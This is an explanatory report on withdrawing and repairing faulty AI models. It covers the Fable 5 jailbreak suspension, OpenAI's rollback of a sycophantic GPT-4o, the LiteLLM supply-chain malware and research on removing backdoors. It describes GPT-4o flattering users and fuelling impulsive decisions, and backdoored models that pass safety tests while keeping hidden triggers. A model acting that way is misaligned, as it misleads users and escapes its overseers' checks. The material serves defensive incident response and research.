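An alias doesn't always keep requests working after a model is retired. When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, the model's undated alias will stop working along with its dated name. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer through Bedrock and Google's managed service, so the same model may fail through one supplier and still work through another.

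### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days before that June retirement, Anthropic's customers lost access to two much newer models without notice. Anthropic had released these models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

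Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June senior officials urged Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to withdraw the model. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment.

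Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

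The shutdown took less than five hours. IsDown (2026), a site that copies companies' status pages, lists Anthropic's suspension notice at 00:50 UTC (8:50 pm Eastern Time), and Herrera and Nolan report that both models were offline by 10 pm. Anthropic also had to ask the cloud companies that sell its models to cut off access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026).

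Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI providers, posted a notice about failing Fable 5 requests more than seven hours after Anthropic posted its own. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June. Fable 5 was still shut down then, so a customer who relied on Netlify's notice could have concluded that the model was back.

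Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. GitHub restored it the same day, according to a post copied by TraeAI (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after. The public had lost access to Fable 5 for almost 19 days, after having it for about three.

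### The reported 90-minute deadline

Several reports say the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The figure seems to come only from people close to the company. One of them told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the White House set that deadline and gave no details of the threat. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also attributes the figure to a source familiar with Anthropic. Neither of the company's public accounts mentions it.

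A senior White House official told Politico that the controls came only after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

These accounts are partly compatible. Politico's source close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him within an hour and 15 minutes. That left about four hours before the directive arrived, enough for both long discussions and a 90-minute ultimatum. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the directive, which took effect immediately. Officials therefore probably did set a 90-minute deadline during the calls, but the directive itself included no notice period, and customers got none of that time.

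### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

Officials disagreed. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Sacks denied that the jailbreak was simple or not serious. Three people familiar with the government's thinking said other companies had raised concerns too. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

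Anthropic has the stronger public case on whether Amazon's findings gave attackers anything new, because it named the models it tested, while the directive gave no details of the government's concern. But Anthropic had a lot to lose and ran the tests itself, and the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first release too restrictive. After the model returned, some complained that it also refused basic biology questions.

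When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model and one of those that could find the same vulnerabilities. This makes sense if the jailbreak was minor. If it was as dangerous as officials feared, some of the danger could remain unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped those requests. The government lifted the controls anyway, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. However, Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, which may have mattered as much to the decision as the classifier did.

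### What customers had to change

On the evening of 12 June, every request that named either model returned an error, according to a developer's post, *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*. People using Copilot could pick another model from a menu, but a company with its own application had to change the model name in its code or settings. Many programs automatically resend failed requests, which helps with a brief fault but not when the provider has withdrawn the model. In that case, the program needs to recognise the error and switch to a substitute.

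Changing the model name takes minutes, but checking that the application still works takes longer because a prompt written for one model may get worse answers from another. Evidence of how customers coped is mostly anecdotal, so it is hard to say how many had a substitute ready.

The substitute can also have problems. Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after the suspension notice. Customers moving from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, but Opus 4.8 had similar errors earlier that week, so the timing is weak evidence of that. A company that cannot tolerate an outage would be safer with a tested substitute from a second provider.

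Some tools can switch models automatically. According to Anthropic, its coding tool Claude Code has an alias called "best" that uses Fable where it is available and otherwise the same model as the "opus" alias. This is convenient for a programmer using the tool directly, but an automated system could change models without its owner noticing.

After Fable 5's return, developers had to monitor refusals as well as errors. When a classifier refuses an API request, the API returns a successful response with a note that the model refused, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A monitoring system that counts only errors would therefore miss a rise in refusals. Developers also have to arrange for another model to handle refused requests, for instance by adding a setting to each request.

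The name claude-fable-5 stayed the same when the service behind it began refusing more requests, so a log that recorded only the version name would show no difference between June and July. To detect such a change, customers also need to record refusals and any switch to another model.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A provider can replace a faulty update more quickly when an earlier version is still good. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT's users had not chosen a fixed version, so OpenAI could apply both the update and the rollback to all of them.

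OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. In the first, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

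OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release checks specifically for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the other results. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model detects flattery poorly, since many people enjoy being flattered.

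OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without replacing the model. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The episode lasted about five days, most of which passed before OpenAI decided to act, so a faster rollback could have saved at most a day. Testing for sycophancy before release could have prevented the problem.

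### Three faults in Claude's servers

OpenAI knew which update was to blame, but Claude gave some users poor answers in August and early September 2025 without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) attributes those answers to three separate faults in the systems that serve the model.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky": later messages from the same user tended to go to the same kind of server, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

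On 25 August Anthropic introduced two more faults. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious errors. The other was a change to how the model selected its next token, which exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the most likely token.

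Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each. User reports therefore seemed contradictory and didn't point to a single cause. The company's regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they could not easily examine bad answers unless users submitted them as feedback.

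Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the first fault began, and finished applying the fix across its own services on 16 September. Replacing the weights would not have helped. Customers could not have found the cause from the version name, because good and bad servers were running the same version. In such cases, the most useful records for a customer to have are the time and the provider's identifier for each request, which the provider may be able to match to a server.

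### Testing a hosted model from outside

Customers can also test whether a hosted model has changed by sending it the same set of prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers statistically. These tests don't always show why the model changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or fine-tuning. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can save answers while the model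 is working well and compare later answers with them.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested a newer method. They sent a short prompt many times, asked for only one token in reply, and averaged the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens. If the average later shifts by more than its normal variation, the model or the system serving it has probably changed. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, a far smaller change than most customers would notice, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. It works only where the provider returns these scores.

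A test this sensitive will also flag harmless hardware changes, and it can still miss changes outside the model. For example, it would not detect a new safety classifier like Fable 5's unless some of the test prompts triggered the classifier.

Faults on a small share of servers are even harder to detect. When 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 55% chance of reaching one at least once. One odd answer in 100 would barely change the average. Routing was also sticky, so all 100 requests could have gone to sound servers. A tester would therefore have needed to send requests from several accounts and look at the unusual answers individually.

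## How is a bad model removed from an organisation's own systems?

An organisation that runs its own models has to remove each bad copy itself. It starts with the list of affected endpoints from its load log and lineage records, and then works through eight steps:

| Step | Who decides | In production | In development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare an incident | Incident commander | Tell the owner of every affected application | Tell every team that has used the model |
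| 2. Block new loads of the bad hash | Registry administrator | Block it in the registry and the serving software | Do the same, and tell staff not to open local copies |
| 3. Cut the model's access to tools and data | Engineer on call | Remove the power to change things first | Remove all access at once |
| 4. Preserve logs and other evidence | Security team | Copy the logs, weights and settings before stopping the server | Do the same, and isolate any machine that may have run malicious code |
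| 5. Switch traffic to a known version | Incident commander, with the application's owner | Use a tested version, another model or human staff | Switch the model off without a replacement |
| 6. Clear caches and container images | Platform engineers | Rebuild any image that contains the file | Search laptops, notebooks and shared drives |
| 7. Trial the replacement | Application's owner | Send it a small share of real requests | Test it on saved requests |
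| 8. Prove that no machine serves the old artifact | Security team | Check every running server | Check each machine as it reconnects |

CoSAI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring the incident and taking a model offline, and has AI engineers carry out both. The commander should consult lawyers before taking a model offline. CoSAI also advises organisations to decide in advance who may disable a model or roll it back. The other assignments in the table are suggestions, based on who usually controls the systems involved.

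CoSAI sets no time limits for its containment and recovery steps. If a vendor proposes one, such as containment within an hour, it is a goal and not evidence of how long the work takes.

### Stopping the model without losing evidence

Responders block new loads of the bad model early because many serving systems replace failed servers automatically. If responders shut down a bad endpoint first, the system may start a new one with the same file. The serving software should refuse to load any file with the bad model's hash, whatever the file's name. The block doesn't affect servers that already have the model in memory, so responders next have to limit what those servers can do.

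The right limits depend on how the application is built. For an agent, CoSAI recommends disabling its tools and tightening its permissions. If the application retrieves documents to answer questions, responders should quarantine any suspect source, and if it remembers earlier conversations, they should reset its memory. A bad model in development can usually be removed immediately. In production, an engineer might first stop a claims model from approving payments but let it keep reading claims for a few minutes while the commander arranges a replacement.

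CoSAI wants responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights and of any database the model searches. This order is hard to follow if an agent is deleting records, because copying a large model takes minutes. A reasonable compromise is to cut off the tools and the network first, which destroys very little evidence, then copy everything, and then stop the server or reset its memory. If responders suspect that someone changed the weights after loading, they also need a copy of the memory contents, which are lost when the server stops.

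The logs should include the system prompt, the users' prompts, the settings and the model's exact answers. Investigators cannot count on recreating an answer later, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. They also need records of any tools and databases that the model used.

### Switching to a replacement

At the invented insurance company, five endpoints were running the backdoored public model. The company can switch off dev-1, dev-3 and staging-2 immediately because no customer depends on them. Prod-2 could move to version 8 of claims-reader, unless the team fine-tuned version 8 from version 7. In that case, the company would have to check the lineage of version 6 too, then go back to that version.

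Prod-3 is harder to fix because Letter-writer has only ever had one version, the bad one. Until a replacement is ready, staff could write the letters themselves, or the company could use a hosted model that it has already tested.

Switching traffic away from a bad model leaves copies of its file behind. They may be in a download cache, on a shared drive, or inside a container image that new servers will start from. Restoring a backup can bring the model back months later. Responders should delete or rebuild all of these, and keep one copy for investigators in storage that no serving software can read.

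A company would ordinarily test a new version by sending it perhaps 1% of requests and leaving the rest with the old version. Here the old version is the bad one, so the rest have to go to the temporary substitute. The length of the trial depends on how rare a fault the company wants to catch. It needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000. With 100,000 requests a day, a 1% trial would take three days and a 5% trial about 14 hours. Neither trial is likely to set off a backdoor, so CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack before the system returns to production and monitoring it more closely afterwards.

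The last step is to confirm that the bad version is gone. The query that found the five endpoints should now return nothing, but it would also miss any server that never wrote to the load log. The security team should therefore compare the log with a list of all running machines and inspect any that are missing from the log. They should also try to load the bad file on a test server to check that the block works. It is better if people who did not do the removal run these checks.

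### Why an older version may not fit

Organisations build a lot around a deployed model and tune most of it to one version, so replacing only the weights can break the application, often without an error message.

Thresholds are a common example. Suppose claims-reader gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 1, and staff investigate every claim above 0.80. Version 8 scores 50 of 1,000 test claims above 0.80. Version 6 ranks the claims in nearly the same order but gives lower scores, so only 20 pass. After a rollback, 30 suspicious claims in every thousand would go through without investigation. The company would have to lower the threshold until it again selects 50 of the test claims, perhaps to 0.66.

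Prompts can fail in a similar way. An instruction that makes one version reply with a bare number may make another add a sentence of explanation, which the next program can't parse. Adapters are a bigger problem because each one stores changes calculated for one set of base weights. If the older version has the same dimensions, the adapter may load normally but make the answers worse.

A company has to rebuild a retrieval index only if it replaces the embedding model that built it, not if it replaces only the model that writes the answers. The embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and the application finds relevant documents by comparing those numbers with the ones for the user's question. Numbers from different embedding models can't be compared, so the company has to process every document again with the new model. At 100 documents a second, a million documents would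 take almost three hours.

The simplest protection is to record the weights, prompts, adapters, index and thresholds as one release and roll them back together. CoSAI's advice on preparation supports this. It includes keeping versions of system prompts and settings, backing up models and embeddings, and regularly testing that they can be restored. Serving software should usually not be rolled back, because an old release of vLLM, even if it suits the old model, might bring back a flaw that the company had already patched.

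### Reviewing earlier outputs

Removing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. An earlier output needs review if the fault could have changed it and somebody still relies on it. Poisoned weights could have affected any answer the model gave. Malicious code in a model's files may have stolen passwords without changing any answers, in which case the passwords matter more than the outputs. After a jailbreak, responders should search the logs for people who used it, and usually don't need to review everyone else's answers. With a flaw in serving software, it is harder to tell which outputs need review, because an attacker who ran code on the server could have altered them.

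The review should start with outputs that still have an effect, such as rejected insurance claims, code that has gone into a product, and answers used to train another model. CoSAI advises tracking which user inputs go into later training data, and the same tracking makes sense for outputs.

The review period for each endpoint begins when it loaded the bad version. At the insurance company, prod-1 ran it for 16 days, and prod-2 had run it for 18 days when the warning came on 4 March. If each handled 200 claims a day, there are 6,800 claims to review. The company could run them through a sound version and have staff read only those where the result differs. If 3% differ, staff would read 204 claims. Some differences will be harmless. The method misses any error that both versions make, so staff should also check a random sample of the remaining claims. If the security firm has published the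 backdoor's trigger, the company should search the claims for it first.

None of this is possible unless the company kept the claims and the model's answers.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 language models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for sharing Python software. No model's weights changed, so a search for bad model hashes would have found nothing. But a gateway stores the access keys for an organisation's hosted models, and responders would normally use it to switch traffic between models.

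The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's build system ran without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and could read the passwords for publishing releases, because every stage of the build shared one environment. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

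Accounts of how long people could download the compromised LiteLLM packages range from about 40 minutes to five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at about 13:38, three hours after the upload. The five-hour figure seems to come from Dholakia and Jaff, who report that the packages had been deleted by 16:00.

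PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which means that downloads stopped at about 13:11. This is almost certainly right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and an independent record supports its timeline. That record, FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, is a log kept by the engineer who discovered the malware. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI and found the malicious file still in it, so the shorter figures of 40 and 46 minutes cannot be correct. The engineer emailed PyPI in the same minute, which matches the time of the first report in PyPI's figures. Deletion came later, but the quarantine had already stopped new downloads.

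An organisation looking for affected machines should still search a longer period, because internal caches could have kept supplying the package. In its notice, LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00, but the scripts it provides there to search build records for the bad versions stop at 12:44 by default. Someone who changed only the date would miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine.

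### Why pinned versions mattered

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but automated build systems often download the same package many times, so this is not the number of victims. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version each time.

Installations restricted to older versions of LiteLLM were safe. On one FutureSearch engineer's laptop, the company's main project was limited to versions below 1.77.3 and kept using 1.70.4, but a code editor plugin fetched the compromised version, 1.82.8, six minutes after its release. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

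Many developers had no such protection. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Some had set only a minimum version, and others had set a maximum that was too high to exclude them. Developers can protect an application with a lock file, which PyPI says must include the hash of each package as well as its version. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any package less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the organisation makes an exception for them.

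A program that downloads a model by name usually gets whatever version the repository holds that day, so it should request an exact revision and check the file's hash.

### Why deleting the package was not enough

The two versions contained much the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7 it ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. It then installed a second program that checked regularly for new instructions. If the malware found the right credentials in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it tried to spread to the other machines.

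Deleting the package removes none of this. Datadog advises organisations to replace every credential the affected machine could reach, look for the second program, review any software they published from exposed systems, and rebuild critical machines from images known to be clean. A first clean-up can also fail. In FutureSearch's log, the engineer had deleted the malicious files, but reopening the code editor triggered the package a second time. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) tells users to clear their package caches for this reason.

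Replacing credentials is also easy to get wrong, and the only good evidence that an old key no longer works is a failed attempt to use it. TechRadar reports that almost five months after the attack, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found them still valid, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

### What Mercor reported

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to help train AI models, is the best-known organisation to confirm that the attack affected it. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to The Record, a Mercor spokesperson said its security team had "moved promptly" to contain the incident and outside forensics experts were helping to investigate. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say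 whether that claim was connected to LiteLLM or whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data.

Mercor's statements include no times or description of what it removed, so they don't show how fast a company can recover. Its reference to "thousands" of affected organisations is consistent with the security firm CloudSEK's estimate of over 2,500. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports this estimate and CloudSEK's warning that the figure comes from a reconstruction of the exposure and needs to be verified by others.

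### The second compromise in October

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their own credentials after the March attack and rebuilt their release system. On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces this version to a master key that someone at the company had accidentally made public in May. The team soon removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody did so. In October an attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all the company's code repositories.

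Two protections from March were weaker this time. The attack reached LiteLLM's container images as well as PyPI, and checking the release's signature would not have exposed it, because LiteLLM's own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Pinning to an earlier release still worked.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. An organisation that removed the package that afternoon but waited until the next day to change its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

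The maintainers learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, which was before 6 am in California. The PyPI release was frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the container registry. Any organisation that relies on a few people to delete images or block a model should always have at least one of them on call.

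## What does a lasting fix require?

Switching to a tested substitute takes a bad model out of use, but someone still has to decide what to do about the fault. A programmer can usually trace a bug to specific lines of code and change only those. Developers can seldom isolate a fault in a model's weights this way, because each answer depends on billions of numbers and each number affects many kinds of answer.

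*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that even a simple fault can be scattered through a model. It examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that have a backdoor switching their output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Some patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Others carried the signal through the model or tracked the output language. Deleting the patterns that most obviously responded to the trigger could therefore have left the backdoor working.

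A repair that changes a model's weights, such as further training, can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which training had this effect. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI found that it had accidentally rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers that didn't use the personality as in those that did.

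### Evidence from planted backdoors

Most of the evidence on repairing weights comes from backdoors, because researchers can plant one, attempt a repair and check whether the backdoor still works. The best-known experiment is "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), its backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model to behave well on prompts that bring out bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made things worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

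An attacker also needs less poisoned data than researchers once assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

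That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this with a backdoor that made a model run a harmful command. After all the clean training, a model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. These results came from using roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as 250 documents contain. With about as much as 250 documents contain, the attack still worked occasionally.

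### Six remedies

The times below are rough estimates for a model with a few billion weights, since few studies report how long a repair takes.

| Remedy | What changes | Rough time | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Nothing in the weights | Hours for an added instruction, weeks for a new classifier | A description of the bad behaviour |
| Further fine-tuning | Many weights, slightly | Hours to days | Examples of good behaviour |
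| Direct editing | Weights in chosen layers | Hours | The trigger |
| Unlearning | Many weights, slightly | Hours to days | The trigger, the attacker's aim, or some of the poisoned data |
| Retraining | Potentially every weight | Days to months | A clean checkpoint and clean data |
| Replacement | The whole model | Minutes to switch, days to test | A sound model of different origin |

Customers of a hosted model can usually only add a filter or replace the model, though some providers also let them fine-tune it without seeing its weights.

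### Filters around the model

A filter, such as a safety classifier, is usually the fastest remedy, but it doesn't change the weights. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready in less than three weeks, and adding an instruction can take minutes. OpenAI used an instruction to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, because the model had started training before the company found the cause. Staff had noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without those instructions, for users who wanted the goblins back. When an organization runs a model itself, a filter protects only the endpoints that use it, and a colleague who copies the weights file gets the fault without the filter.

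Filters work less well against faults that nobody has described. Lai, Carlini and colleagues studied a backdoor that sent users' questions to an outside server in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). They ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on 409 samples from a backdoored model's training. It flagged 13 as unsafe, but none of these involved the backdoor. The classifier is designed to detect harmful text, and the backdoor's requests to the server looked like ordinary tool use.

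Some filters are designed to counter backdoors. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's answers differed in meaning from known safe ones, and also asked it control questions. Their system caught 85% of the bad behaviour with no false alarms, but they tested it on only one backdoored model. *CleanGen* (2024) describes a filter that runs a second model alongside the suspect one. If the suspect model strongly favours a suspicious token, the filter substitutes the second model's choice. The method worked even when the second model had a different backdoor, but it would probably fail if both had the same one, which is a risk when an organisation picks two models from the same family.

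### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a bad model on good examples is cheap and needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it is unreliable. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared several repairs on Gemma and Qwen models with 4 billion weights. The figures are averages over six backdoors, with Gemma first and Qwen second:

| Repair | Triggered prompts that still worked | Change in capability | Change in harmful answers (percentage points) |
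|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| The same, with the trigger added to each prompt | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| Fine-tuning that also keeps neighbouring layers consistent | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| Suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |
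| Direct editing (NEEDLE) | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |

The results of clean fine-tuning vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations above 40 points. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its own repair has worked.

Further training sometimes deactivates or weakens a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

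But clean training can also strengthen a backdoor. Lai and colleagues started with models that showed the backdoored behaviour in at most 0.2% of answers. After reinforcement learning on clean data, it appeared in 40–98% of answers to prompts like those in the training, and in 13–30% of answers to unfamiliar ones. This happened in both an open Qwen model and Claude Haiku 4.5. The behaviour helped the models answer correctly, so the training rewarded it. When the researchers planted the backdoor with less poisoned data, the same training did not strengthen it. A developer who trains a repaired model further should therefore repeat the backdoor tests afterwards.

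### Direct editing of weights

Kim and colleagues got much better results by calculating a change to the weights instead of training. Their method, NEEDLE, starts from the fact that a layer of a model passes on its results as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a direction in space. They ran the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the difference at each layer. This gave a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. If b has length 1 and W is the table of weights that writes a layer's output, the simplest edit is:

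new W = W − b(bᵀW)

The term bᵀW is the part of the layer's output along b, so subtracting it stops the layer from writing in that direction.

The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, the simple edit cut the backdoor's success to 5.5% but increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions linked to refusal and removes from b everything it shares with them. If u is what remains, the edit becomes:

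new W = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

This still removes the output along b but leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects for small shifts that earlier edits cause. In the same test, the increase in harmful answers fell to 5.8 points, and the backdoor worked on 3% of triggered prompts.

NEEDLE eliminated the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, at least on the test prompts. It did worst on backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests, probably because they closely resemble the behaviour that the method protects. Those backdoors still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

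NEEDLE's main limitation is that it needs the trigger, which a security firm may publish or a scanner may recover. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, then ranks the phrases most likely to be the trigger. It worked on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the weights file and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a harder kind of backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code. A scan followed by a direct edit is probably the most promising repair for a self-run model. However, Kim and colleagues assumed the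 trigger was already known, so their figures don't show how well the two would work together.

### Unlearning

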